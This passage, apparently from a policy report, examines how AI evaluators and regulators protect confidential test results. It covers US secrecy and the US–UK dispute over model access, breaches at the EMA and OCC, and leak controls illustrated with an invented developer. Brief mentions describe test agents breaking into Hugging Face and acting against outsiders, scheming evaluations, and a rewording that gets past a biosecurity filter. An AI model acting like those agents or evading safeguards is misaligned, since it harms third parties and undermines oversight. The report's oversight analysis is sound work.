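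The government identified the draft order from May as its record of the program's legal authority, and withheld that too. Its list describes no record that sets out the terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE. In the documents it reviewed for its 6 November article, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. A judge can test claims like these by reading the records in private, though courts tend to defer to the government on national security.

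### The request to keep models from Britain

AISI has voluntary arrangements with American developers to test their models before release. In late September 2026, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

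A senior US official said the government wanted to review each model and secure American systems before American partners received it. "Because they're American companies," the official explained, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. In giving this reason, the official did not accuse AISI of leaking a developer's material or mention the July incident in which AISI's test agents acted against outsiders.

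Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, describing the model as available only to a set of US organizations. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, quotes Anthropic as saying that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and foreign partners as soon as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had not received the model. He pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

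The two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on technology gave Britain little protection. In it, they said they intended to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI, including by improving their understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities and exchanging staff, but they did not firmly commit to doing so. AISI also depends on the developers' consent, so developers could cut off its access at Washington's request without anyone breaking an agreement with Britain.

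On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and the next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test the most powerful models before release. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays The Telegraph's report that the change covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen).

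When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He was still confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

### What government institutes could share

The September request concerned models that companies give directly to AISI. Governments also have to decide what their institutes should share with each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what the British and American institutes should give to an international network of similar bodies.

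For information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it includes potentially sensitive proprietary material and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or increase risks to national security. If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share it. If either answer is yes, they should withhold it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should judge uncertain cases one by one.

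| Default | Information | What this might mean for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Share | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | A rule for comparing a model fairly with human virologists |
| Judge case by case | Test results after release, detailed testing methods, early research, forecasts of risk | The 57 per cent score once Heron is on sale |
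| Withhold from the network | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at developers, a model's internals and training secrets | The same score a month earlier, or Calder's method of selecting data |

If a score leaks before Heron's release, competitors learn what Calder is about to sell. After release, competitors can test Heron themselves, so the same leak does Calder much less harm. Elicitation methods can remain sensitive even then.

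Thurnherr puts access to unreleased models in the most restricted group. This does not clearly support the White House, because the proposal concerns a network of many countries and leaves room for sharing with close allies, and Britain is one of the closest allies of the United States. The proposal also predates the events of 2026, and its ratings are Thurnherr's judgement, not findings about actual leaks. Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and wants later work to divide the categories more finely.

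### What AISI discloses and protects

AISI has a strong incentive to keep developers' secrets because developers can refuse to work with it, but it still makes some information public. De Zoete told Parliament which recent model AISI had tested and which it had not received, whereas the US government has refused to release even the names of its trusted partners. AISI also offers its testing software, Inspect, to other institutes. Thurnherr puts this software among the easiest things to share because outsiders can use it to run their own tests without seeing any developer's results.

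AISI's report on its July incident shows that AISI can publish its own mistakes, and name the models involved, without publishing a developer's model design. The reports of the September dispute give much less detail about AISI's everyday precautions, such as how many people can open a developer's files or how long AISI keeps them. A developer can ask AISI about these precautions before handing over a model, but the public can't easily judge them.

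### The case for secrecy

The best reason for secrecy is that some findings would help attackers. If the NSA discovers that a model can break into widely used software, publishing the test would show attackers where to look before anyone has fixed the flaw. The agency may also have built its benchmark from what it knows about foreign governments' methods, in which case a published question could reveal to another state that the NSA had been watching it.

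Developers' trust is another reason for secrecy. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares their secrets too widely, particularly if the institute has no power to demand them. This argument supports keeping a developer's model design and customer lists secret, but it is weaker for rules that the government wrote itself.

Limiting the number of foreign testers also removes some places from which a thief could steal a model, but not the main one, which is the AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models, as Butcher reports. Keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI would not have made Anthropic's own computers any safer.

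### The case for disclosure

Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out can't know why. The government has used its powers to restrict some models and has chosen who may use others early. This gives it opportunities for favoritism, and nobody outside can check whether it has taken them, so the group's argument doesn't depend on proving that officials have favored anyone. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of groups makes the related argument that members of Congress need the framework to write good laws on frontier AI.

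Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Within about six weeks of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR and Redwood had published long accounts of the incident. Protect Democracy points out that researchers studying this behavior can't know whether the government's review tests for it. They may be repeating work officials have already done, or assuming officials are doing work that nobody has started. Outside review has found errors in reports by capable developers, including Anthropic, and there is no obvious reason to expect fewer in government reports that almost nobody reads.

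Testing by more than one government helps here too. Thurnherr warns that institutes that never repeat each other's work could create a "research monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same methods. If CAISI fails to draw out a model's full abilities, AISI might succeed with a different approach, but only if it has the model.

Allies also need time to prepare. American and British hospitals often use the same software, so a model that can find flaws in it endangers both. The White House's approach would have let American organizations make repairs first, while British officials waited without knowing what to look for. Narayan said two British government pilots had already used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Testing a stronger model a few weeks late could leave such weaknesses open for longer.

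The argument for disclosure is strongest for the framework's procedures, weaker for test results, and weakest for the benchmark. The government could publish a model's overall level of risk and the date of the test while keeping the questions and transcripts classified. It could also show the full results to congressional committees and to cleared testers at AISI. The public would still have to rely on people it can't check, but more of those people would be able to object.

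## What breaches at bank and medicines regulators show

No AI regulator has publicly reported losing a developer's evaluation report. Medicines and bank regulators have collected companies' secrets for much longer, and intruders have accessed some of those secrets. In late 2020, hackers stole vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, and later published some of them in altered form. In February 2025, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, learned that someone had been reading its email for well over a year.

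### The stolen vaccine documents

On 9 December 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that intruders had accessed documents about their COVID-19 vaccine on an EMA server. *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency* (Kemp and Hennop, 2020) reported that both companies said nobody had breached their own systems. The companies' defences could not protect the copies that the regulator held. Moderna later confirmed that the hackers had accessed documents from its discussions with EMA before its formal application, according to NetSec.news' *Hackers Behind European Medicines Agency Cyberattack Publish Stolen COVID-19 Vaccine Data*.

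EMA described only in outline how the intruders got in. It said that the breach affected a single IT application and that the intruders mainly wanted data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. *Updated* (Oakes, 2021) noted that EMA named neither the application nor the attacker. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the intruders used a stolen password, a software flaw or something else, so the case shows more about the consequences of a breach than about how to prevent one.

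The documents appeared on hacking forums as early as 31 December. FDAnews' *Hacked Documents on COVID-19 Vaccines Were ‘Manipulated,’ EMA Says* states that on 11 January the Italian security firm Yarix reported finding 50 files about the authorization and marketing of the Pfizer vaccine on the dark web. The security company Bitdefender, citing the news site Bleeping Computer, listed screenshots of emails, EMA's peer-review comments, Word files and slides among the leaked material. So the thieves had taken some of the reviewers' discussion as well as the companies' submissions.

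On 15 January, EMA announced that the leak included internal emails from November about its evaluation of the vaccines, and that the perpetrators had "manipulated" some of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. A later EMA update clarified that the individual emails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had selected and combined material from different users, made screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added titles. Someone who read only the first announcement could easily have thought that the perpetrators had rewritten the emails.

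### Why an altered leak is hard to answer

An altered leak is harder for a regulator to answer than a complete forgery, which it can deny, or a genuine document, which it can acknowledge and explain. EMA could not truthfully disown the emails, but confirming they were real risked lending credibility to the thieves' selection and titles. Publishing the complete exchanges would have exposed more confidential discussion, possibly including companies' secrets. The criminal investigation also limited what EMA could say.

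Digital signatures would not have solved this problem. They can prove that a file is unchanged, so they would expose an invented sentence, but each genuine email would pass the check even if the collection as a whole was misleading.

Calder, the invented developer, would find it even harder to respond. Suppose a reviewer of Heron's report writes on Monday that the biological filter is useless, then withdraws the remark on Wednesday after learning that only one kind of rewording gets past it. A thief publishes Monday's message beside the 57 per cent score under the title "Calder knew", without mentioning that the score comes from the version that never refuses. Calder's best reply would be to publish Wednesday's message, but that message describes how to get past the filter.

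EMA could cite some public evidence. It had published its scientific assessments of the vaccines it had authorized, and an official laboratory in an EU member state independently checked each batch. An agency that publishes less has less evidence to cite. For example, if someone circulated a false score from the NSA's classified benchmark, the US government would have to declassify the real score or ask people to take its word.

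A regulator also has an interest in claiming that an embarrassing leak was manipulated. Its claim is more credible if it specifies what the thieves changed. EMA's later update described the changes in general terms but did not identify the altered documents. A regulator or developer can also prepare for leaks by publishing serious disagreements among reviewers with the assessment, so that a thief has less to reveal.

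### Reading a bank regulator's email

The OCC breach involved far more material. Hackers had access to about 103 email accounts and roughly 150,000 messages from May 2023 until early 2025, according to *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025). The article's sources were two unnamed people and a draft letter to Congress. The accounts included those of senior deputy comptrollers and supervisors of international banking. Nobody had publicly identified the hackers when the article appeared.

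In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said the intruder had used a service account, which software normally uses for routine tasks. The account had administrator privileges and could open other people's mailboxes, so compromising it put multiple mailboxes at risk. Microsoft's security team noticed unusual activity on the account on 11 February 2025 and told the OCC, which confirmed the intrusion and disabled the account. The OCC had missed the intrusion for about 21 months.

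The emails and attachments contained information about banks' financial condition that the OCC used in examinations and called highly sensitive. Banks also regularly send the agency reports on their cyber defences and vulnerabilities, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Some of what they send concerns National Security Letters, government demands that can reveal the targets of secret terrorism and espionage investigations. In mid-April, the OCC had not yet told banks whether the hackers had obtained any cybersecurity information.

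In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC reported only a "limited number of affected email accounts" and said there was no sign of any impact on the financial sector (OCC, 2025). On 8 April it told Congress that the breach was a major incident. Some banks learned from Bloomberg how serious the breach was, according to Robertson and colleagues.

### What the banks stopped sending

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then paused electronic information sharing with the OCC, according to unnamed sources cited by Robertson and colleagues. S&P Global, citing media reports, says Bank of America did too, but Robertson and colleagues could not establish what that bank had done. Citigroup, which was under tighter OCC oversight than its competitors, did not limit its sharing.

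The OCC kept some access to the banks' information. It said its examiners working inside banks could still see what they needed. Banks could also deliver paper or flash drives, though advisers told S&P Global that these were less efficient. But David Weber, a former OCC lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the pause signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". There is no public measure of how much the OCC missed, so it is unclear whether he was right.

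Vaccine makers had more reason than banks to keep sharing documents, because they needed EMA's approval to sell their products, whereas a large bank that already has a licence can delay sending a file and still operate. EMA said the attack had not affected its timetable for COVID-19 medicines, which suggests that companies kept supplying documents. Citigroup's decision also fits the idea that companies keep sharing when they depend more on the regulator's goodwill, but a handful of companies is weak evidence.

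Banks also used the breach to seek broader changes. In June 2025, the securities-industry association SIFMA and three other trade groups told the Treasury secretary that regulators' systems attract attackers because they are "concentrated repositories" of many companies' secrets (SIFMA, 2025). The groups wanted banks to keep their most sensitive files on their own systems and asked regulators to combine overlapping examinations.

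The trade groups have an interest in lighter supervision, so their letter is not neutral evidence. But they cited an official inspector's finding that another regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, lacked adequate controls on access to confidential supervisory information. They also complained that some local OCC examiners still expected banks to send sensitive data through the usual channels while OCC headquarters was handling the breach.

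### Email and the official filing systems

Banks have official ways to send files to the OCC, including a portal called BankNet and a system for large transfers. In its 2025 letter, the OCC said its security consultants had found no sign that the intruder moved from email into other systems. Even if the intruder stayed in email, material already in the mailboxes had little protection. If an examiner downloads a bank's report from a secure portal and emails it to a colleague, the portal's access rules no longer cover that copy. They may also discuss the worst findings in the email itself, so an intruder could learn them without opening the report.

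A portal can have flaws too. In February 2026, an independent researcher reported a vulnerability in BankNet and related systems, including the one for large files. As with the email breach, an outsider found the problem before the agency did. The OCC fixed the vulnerability the next day and suspended the systems while staff examined months of activity logs. According to the OCC (2026), they concluded that nobody else had got in and no data had been taken.

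In July 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC changed how they handle the most sensitive material, such as network diagrams and detailed results of test attacks. Under their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach for the Handling of Highly* (2026), a bank identifies such files and discusses them with its examiners. The examiners may read them at the bank, view them on the bank's computers or accept a redacted version. With approval from their supervisors, they can take a full copy if they need one for the record.

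The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and had signed the 2025 letter, welcomed the change and said it reduced risk "without compromising supervisory effectiveness". Examiners have had little time to test that claim. A bank might label a file highly sensitive because it is embarrassing, so it matters that examiners can dispute the label.

The regulators also promised to warn affected banks within 72 hours. According to their press release, this period starts at discovery (OCC's *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information During Bank* (2026)). Under the statement itself, it starts only after the agency has reason to believe that a compromise has occurred and has worked out which banks it affects. In 2025 the OCC was still reviewing the stolen emails two months after it discovered the breach, so this promise might not have helped the banks much.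 The promise is also not legally enforceable.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI regulators are starting to collect secrets as bank and medicines regulators do. The EU's AI Office is due to receive detailed reports from most of the leading developers, and its staff will need to discuss them. The office could keep the findings out of ordinary email by holding comments and drafts in the same protected system as the reports.

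The banks' reaction also suggests that government testers could lose voluntary cooperation after a breach. JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon paused electronic sharing with an agency even though it has legal power to examine them. OpenAI could more easily stop giving models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to demand them. The AI Office can fine a developer for withholding required information, but the developer could still share less of the information that the law doesn't require.

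A breach does not always end cooperation. Anthropic widened METR's access after METR had two security incidents, though METR believes it lost nothing sensitive in either. An evaluator would find it harder to keep a developer's trust if it lost the developer's reports and the developer learned the details from a journalist.

### Where it fails

The OCC supervised 1,010 institutions in September 2025, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). If one bank delays handing over its files, the agency can still learn a lot about the industry from the others. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an AI regulator could lose much of its information about the industry if one of them stopped cooperating. But with so few developers, officials could realistically visit each one's premises to read the most dangerous parts of every report, which would be harder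 to arrange for a thousand banks.

AI agencies are also smaller. The OCC had about 2,071 examiners, and some were already working inside the large banks when electronic sharing stopped. The AI Office and California's emergency-management agency rely mainly on what developers send them, so a similar pause could leave them with almost nothing to read. A smaller agency has fewer mailboxes to protect but may also have fewer security staff to notice an intruder, and the two breaches don't show which matters more.

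The potential harm also differs. A bank that is warned promptly can fix the weakness described in a stolen report, whereas a warning cannot undo the leak of advice on making a biological weapon. Bank records and vaccine submissions can also be sensitive, but a hazardous AI transcript could help someone harm people who have no connection with the company or its customers.

An AI regulator could delete many files sooner than a bank regulator, because test scores lose much of their commercial value once a model is on sale. It would still have to protect elicitation methods and hazardous biological advice for longer. An intruder who read the regulator's email for 21 months, as one did at the OCC, would also see each new result while it was still commercially valuable.

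## How compartments, access limits and audit reduce leaks

Whoever broke into the OCC's email read 103 mailboxes through a single service account. Developers and regulators can limit the damage from such a theft by giving each reader access to less material, keeping copies off readers' own computers, closing accounts on time and recording who opened what. These measures also make a reviewer's work harder, and some can stop reviewers from noticing a danger.

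Researchers have recommended these measures more than they have tested them. Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for most of the kinds of risk they identify, from hardware security keys to agreements on destroying data. They based the list on existing research and their experts' advice, and they want real-world data on how well the controls work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably contain the risk of leaks with safeguards that other industries already use. Routine use in those industries shows that reviewers can work under these safeguards, but it doesn't show how many leaks they prevent.

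### Separate annexes and tiered versions

Calder, the invented developer, can split the virology transcripts, the filter's weakness, and the training and release plans in Heron's report into separate annexes, each with its own readers. It can also write versions at different levels of detail, so that the finance director gets a two-page summary and a biosecurity reviewer gets the methods and raw scores. Either way, a careless or disloyal reader, or an intruder with one stolen password, can expose less of the report.

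How much a reader sees should depend on what they have to decide. Charnock and colleagues suggest something similar for outside evaluators, with three levels of access:

- **AL1:** the evaluator can question the model but learns little else about it. This might be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2:** the evaluator also gets a partial view of the model's internals and substantial documentation, which might suit a model with much greater capabilities.
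- **AL3:** the evaluator has full access to the internals and comprehensive information. This might suit a case in which the decision to release the model depends on the evaluator's results.

By that reasoning, a reviewer whose findings could stop Heron's release has a strong claim to read the annexes.

Protection can also vary with the type of information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends ordinary access under a non-disclosure agreement for procedural documents, but a closed environment with time limits and monitoring for technical ones. Heron's report contains both, so a single rule for all sixty pages would be too strict for the procedural pages or too loose for the technical ones.

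Someone at Calder has to keep the versions consistent, or a mistake corrected in an annex may remain in the summary. People who read only the summary can't check it against the evidence. Anyone who obtains two versions can compare them and see which passages Calder considered too sensitive for the shorter one.

The theft of METR's key is some evidence that compartments work, since the researcher whose server exposed it held nothing sensitive. But this is only one case, and METR investigated it itself.

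### An illustrative calculation with sixty readers

Nobody knows how often reviewers leak reports, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose sixty people read Heron's whole report, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 45 per cent.

Calder then moves everything sensitive into the three annexes, gives each annex to a different group of ten people, and gives the other thirty people a harmless summary. The chance that any given annex leaks is now 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. The chance that at least one annex leaks is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent, and the chance that all three leak is 0.096³, or about 0.09 per cent.

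The chance of a leak falls from 45 to 26 per cent only because half as many people see anything sensitive. Calder could get the same reduction by giving the whole report to thirty people, but then any leak could expose all of it. Splitting the material among those thirty makes a leak of the whole report rare, though it doesn't make a leak of some part less likely.

If Calder keeps all three annexes on one server, which has a 5 per cent chance of a breach, the chance of losing all three rises to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0009), or about 5 per cent, nearly sixty times what it was. The server is a shared point of failure, as is an administrator who can open every folder.

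| Arrangement | Chance that something sensitive leaks | Chance that everything leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty people read the whole report | 45% | 45% |
| Thirty people read the whole report | 26% | 26% |
| Three annexes with ten readers each | 26% | 0.09% |
| Three annexes on one server with a 5% risk of a breach | 30% | 5% |
| Three annexes on three servers, each with a separate 5% risk | 37% | 0.3% |

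Using three servers makes it more likely that some material leaks, because an intruder has three places to try, but much less likely that all of it does. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each annex could do if it leaked alone. A leak of the rewording that defeats Heron's filter would be serious even if the training plans stayed safe. Calder would do better to cut that annex's readers from ten to three, which would reduce the chance that one of them leaks it from 9.6 to 3 per cent.

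The calculation also makes compartments look safer than they are, because it assumes that each reader leaks independently of the others. The same false login page might fool several readers, or the same dispute with management might anger them. When leaks tend to happen together, there is less chance of at least one leak but more chance of losing all three annexes.

### OpenAI's "tents"

OpenAI has used compartments to protect whole projects. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had adopted "tenting", under which only staff formally "read in" to a project could see information about it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays the report, says the system walled off code, data and even conversations between teams, and that OpenAI had applied it to its o1 model in 2024. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals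 new AI battle* adds that the system separated even senior staff from one another, depending on the project.

Both articles rely on the Financial Times, so they do not confirm each other. The newspaper's sources were several people close to the company, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former engineer's account from the same month, offers more independent support. The engineer called OpenAI "a very secretive place", could not tell anyone in detail what they were working on, and described several Slack workspaces with different permissions. This account is consistent with the newspaper's report but doesn't establish its details.

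OpenAI's compartments reportedly slowed work and made collaboration between teams harder. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The person said OpenAI later gave more people access to what they needed without giving them the rest, which suggests that the early compartments were too large. If Calder's only choices were everything or nothing, a reviewer who needed one of Heron's scores would have to receive the virology answers too.

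It is unclear how many leaks the tents prevented, partly because outsiders have no record of leaks that didn't happen. The former engineer regularly saw news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally, and in September 2026 OpenAI was investigating how details of Astra's design might have reached a news site. But the sources of those stories may have been people who were authorized to have the information, and compartments can't stop such people from talking.

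### Managed devices

A managed device is a computer that the developer owns, configures and can monitor. The developer can block copying to memory sticks, encrypt the disk and erase the device if it is stolen. These controls help against accidents, intruders and reviewers who would otherwise keep a copy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest either giving auditors monitored devices or having them work on the developer's premises. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since required similar arrangements.

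Evaluators may lose the use of their own software, and they lose some privacy from the company they are checking. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer can't observe or influence the tests. Doing both is hard on a laptop the developer monitors. One compromise would be to record file transfers and outside connections but not the evaluator's notes or test questions.

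Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list, and assign most of the procedural and contractual ones to the developer and evaluator jointly. This makes sense when the evaluator works on the developer's systems, but when METR accidentally exposed its own transcript database, only METR could fix the exposure. The list includes a security assessment of the evaluator before it gets access, which might find such a weakness. The list does not cover regulators, whose systems a developer also can't configure.

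### Reading rooms

In a reading room, a reviewer can study material but can't take it away. Some reading rooms are physical, and others are isolated digital environments called "clean rooms". Brundage and colleagues note that companies considering a merger use clean rooms together with "clean teams", people who see the other company's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues write that on-site document rooms and escorts are also routine in other industries.

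A reading room prevents a reviewer from attaching the report to the wrong email, and a stolen password is of no use to someone who can't get into the building. The room protects long documents better than short ones, because a reviewer can't memorize sixty pages of transcripts but could easily remember the single sentence that gets past Heron's filter. Calder might therefore describe the kind of weakness to most reviewers and show the exact wording only to those who must test the repair.

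Reviewers who use a reading room have to travel, work during office hours and often do without their usual tools. These limits matter when there is a lot of evidence. METR's check for gaps in OpenAI's transcripts, for example, would have been very slow with paper copies. A reading room for technical evidence needs computers that can search and analyse the files, and someone nearby who can explain what the files contain.

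### Remote access without download

A developer can also keep the file on its own server and display it on the reviewer's screen. The reviewer doesn't have to travel, and the developer can withdraw access at any time.

Hurel and colleagues describe a leak that occurred after approved people received copies instead. In February 2023 Meta gave outside researchers the underlying files of its LLaMA model, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta could not get it back. The researchers could have run many of their tests through a remote interface, without holding the files. Remote access protects a report less well than a model, however, because a reader can photograph the screen.

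Limits on the number of pages or queries make wholesale copying slower and easier to notice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes a precedent in which Apollo Research could read the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini only at a limited rate while testing them for scheming.

A tight query limit can leave an evaluator unable to tell a minor flaw from a serious one. Calder's team got past Heron's filter in 3 of 50 attempts, or 6 per cent, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 16 per cent for the true rate. If an evaluator succeeded in 30 of 500 attempts, the interval would narrow to roughly 4 to 8 per cent.

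### Encrypted computation

The evaluator and developer can run some tests without showing each other their secrets. They can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the hardware encrypts the memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Each side can first check a signed record from the hardware to confirm which software is running. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions. The software runs the test and releases only the results they agreed to share.

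An outside evaluator could use this method to test Heron on its own secret questions without revealing them to Calder or receiving a copy of the model. Calder therefore could not train its next model on the questions, accidentally or deliberately, and an intruder could not steal the model from the evaluator.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues could cite only trials that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had run, using software called PySyft, on small systems that were not in commercial use. *Double Blind Evals*, published in November 2026, describes a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the AILuminate benchmark, using an enclave on an Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud. The paper claims this was the first such test of one organization's proprietary frontier-class model against another's closed benchmark.

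The trial is good evidence that the method works on a real commercial model, though Flash Lite is smaller and older than the models that cause the most concern. Google and OpenMined, the organization behind PySyft, took part in the study, so it would be useful for a group with no stake in the technology to repeat it.

An enclave protects the questions and the model, but someone still has to read the findings. Letting the evaluator see Heron's virology answers takes hazardous text out of the enclave, while withholding them removes the best evidence for explaining a low score. Charnock and colleagues also wrote that enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools would probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before wide use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure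 auditing systems that are possible and those that organizations have put in place.

### Closing accounts on time

Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that are disabled automatically. Hurel and colleagues add end-of-project checklists and searches for dormant accounts. These measures stop former evaluators from reading the material and make old passwords useless to a thief. If the weekly risk of theft is small and constant, an account that closes after four weeks carries about a thirteenth of the risk of one that stays open for a year.

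Hurel and colleagues give no strong example of the danger. They cite a contractor that left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's AI open to anyone, but they acknowledge that the cause was a wrong setting, with no evidence of malicious use. Their risk table marks access that outlasts its purpose as not applicable to evaluation data, even though they write that this worsens threats across every type of access. Perhaps they assumed that someone who has already copied a result no longer needs the account. But a report goes through many drafts, and an intruder who keeps access could read each new one. The intruder at the OCC could read new messages for 21 months.

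Reviewers may still have questions when their access ends, and may want to check a correction that the developer makes after seeing their draft. Calder should therefore name someone who can renew an account within a day. If an agreement requires the evaluator to delete its transcripts, the evaluator can't defend its findings if Calder later disputes them. Calder and the evaluator could leave a sealed copy with a third party, but that copy would also need to be protected.

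### Audit logs

An audit log can discourage leaks and help investigators after one occurs, but it can't stop a leak on its own. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests combining logs with software that looks for unusual behaviour and response procedures agreed in advance by both sides. This combination could reveal "scope creep", in which evaluators open material outside the agreed review, as well as misuse of material they are allowed to open.

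The paper also recommends that the two sides agree on access rights before the review begins, so that the developer can't restrict access when the evaluators find something worrying. Without such an agreement, Calder might treat an evaluator's sensible follow-up as an intrusion. Evaluators can't predict everything they will need, so they also need a fast way to request more access, though the paper warns that granting it too quickly can expose systems before safeguards are ready.

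Logs are more useful alongside compartments. If all sixty people had read the whole report, Calder would have sixty suspects after a leak. With compartments, a leak of the filter annex alone would leave ten suspects, and the log might show that four of them had opened it that month. The log would identify only accounts, however, and someone else might have used one of the four with a lost password.

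A log also covers only the systems it is connected to. Hindustan Times reported that, according to Tomek Korbak, OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he had contacted a third party "through unsanctioned channels". A company's own logs would not normally capture Signal messages on employees' personal phones. Somebody also has to read the log, as METR learned after activity on its stolen key went unnoticed for weeks.

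The log also shows what the evaluator is examining. If Calder's managers see that METR has opened the same safety memo nine times, they can guess what the report will criticize and prepare a defence, or speak to the memo's author. An employee planning to report a danger might avoid opening the relevant file. Calder could reduce these problems by giving the log to security staff outside the team under review and letting them view individual entries only after an alert.

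### Marked copies

A developer can also give each reader a slightly different text. Suppose Calder finds six places in Heron's report where either of two wordings would do, such as "began" or "started". That gives 2⁶, or 64, combinations, enough for each of the sixty readers to have their own. Calder records who received which combination. If a newspaper prints the passage, Calder can check the wording against this record to see whose copy it matches.

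Marked copies work mostly by deterring deliberate leaks and unauthorized sharing. They identify the copy that leaked, but someone may have stolen that copy from its reader. A leaker can also defeat the marks by paraphrasing or by quoting only a little. For example, a quoted sentence containing one mark would leave Calder with about thirty suspects.

Two readers who compare their copies can find every place where the wording differs and mix the versions. If the two possible wordings at each place are labelled A and B, readers with AAAAAA and AAAABB can publish AAAAAB, which may belong to a colleague who did nothing wrong. This is likely with only six marks, because 60 of the 64 combinations are in use. Twenty marks would give more than a million combinations, so a mixed copy would almost never match an innocent reader's if Calder had assigned them at random. The two readers could still partly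 hide their identities, and Calder would have to find twenty harmless places to vary the wording.

Few words in a risk report can safely be varied between copies. Calder shouldn't alter numbers, words that express confidence, such as "probably", or anything in a transcript, since that would falsify evidence. Reviewers may also waste time if they quote the same sentence to each other and find that their copies differ. The marks could also expose an employee who lawfully gave the report to a regulator, so Calder needs a rule against using them to identify such employees.

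Hurel and colleagues recommend watermarking a model's outputs to protect against theft of the model, but they do not include marked copies of reports among their controls. The case for marking copies of reports therefore rests on the arithmetic and on plausible deterrence, not on a measured reduction in leaks.

### Limits on moving between rival developers

Controls on files do little to stop evaluators from sharing what they remember. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, mainly to prevent conflicts of interest. The experience they cite from finance and information security concerns biased audits rather than leaks. A waiting period should still protect some secrets, because training methods and release plans go out of date. It would do less to protect a hazardous biological procedure, which may be just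 as dangerous two years later.

Evaluators would also lose access to scarce experts. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting someone who recently left a developer do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor instead of leading the audit. An evaluator could also assign different staff to rival developers and keep their files separate, like the clean teams in a merger. Hurel and colleagues propose contract terms that forbid the competitive use of what an evaluator learns, though a developer would have trouble proving that a rival's good idea came from an evaluator.

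Completely separating the work on different developers would lose some safety knowledge. An evaluator who has studied two companies' filters may recognize a shared weakness that neither company's staff could see. The evaluator's managers could let a small group compare weaknesses across developers but keep information about each developer's training methods separate, since that information is worth more to a competitor.

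### Dangers that appear only when findings are combined

Compartments can hide a risk from every reader if recognising it requires facts from several annexes. Suppose the ten readers of the biology annex learn that Heron's answers beat the virologists', but expect the filter to block dangerous requests. The ten readers of the filter annex know that a rewording gets past the filter in 6 per cent of attempts, which seems tolerable because they don't know how good the answers are. The readers of the third annex know that customers' software will be able to resend refused requests without limit, but they think of this only as a convenience.

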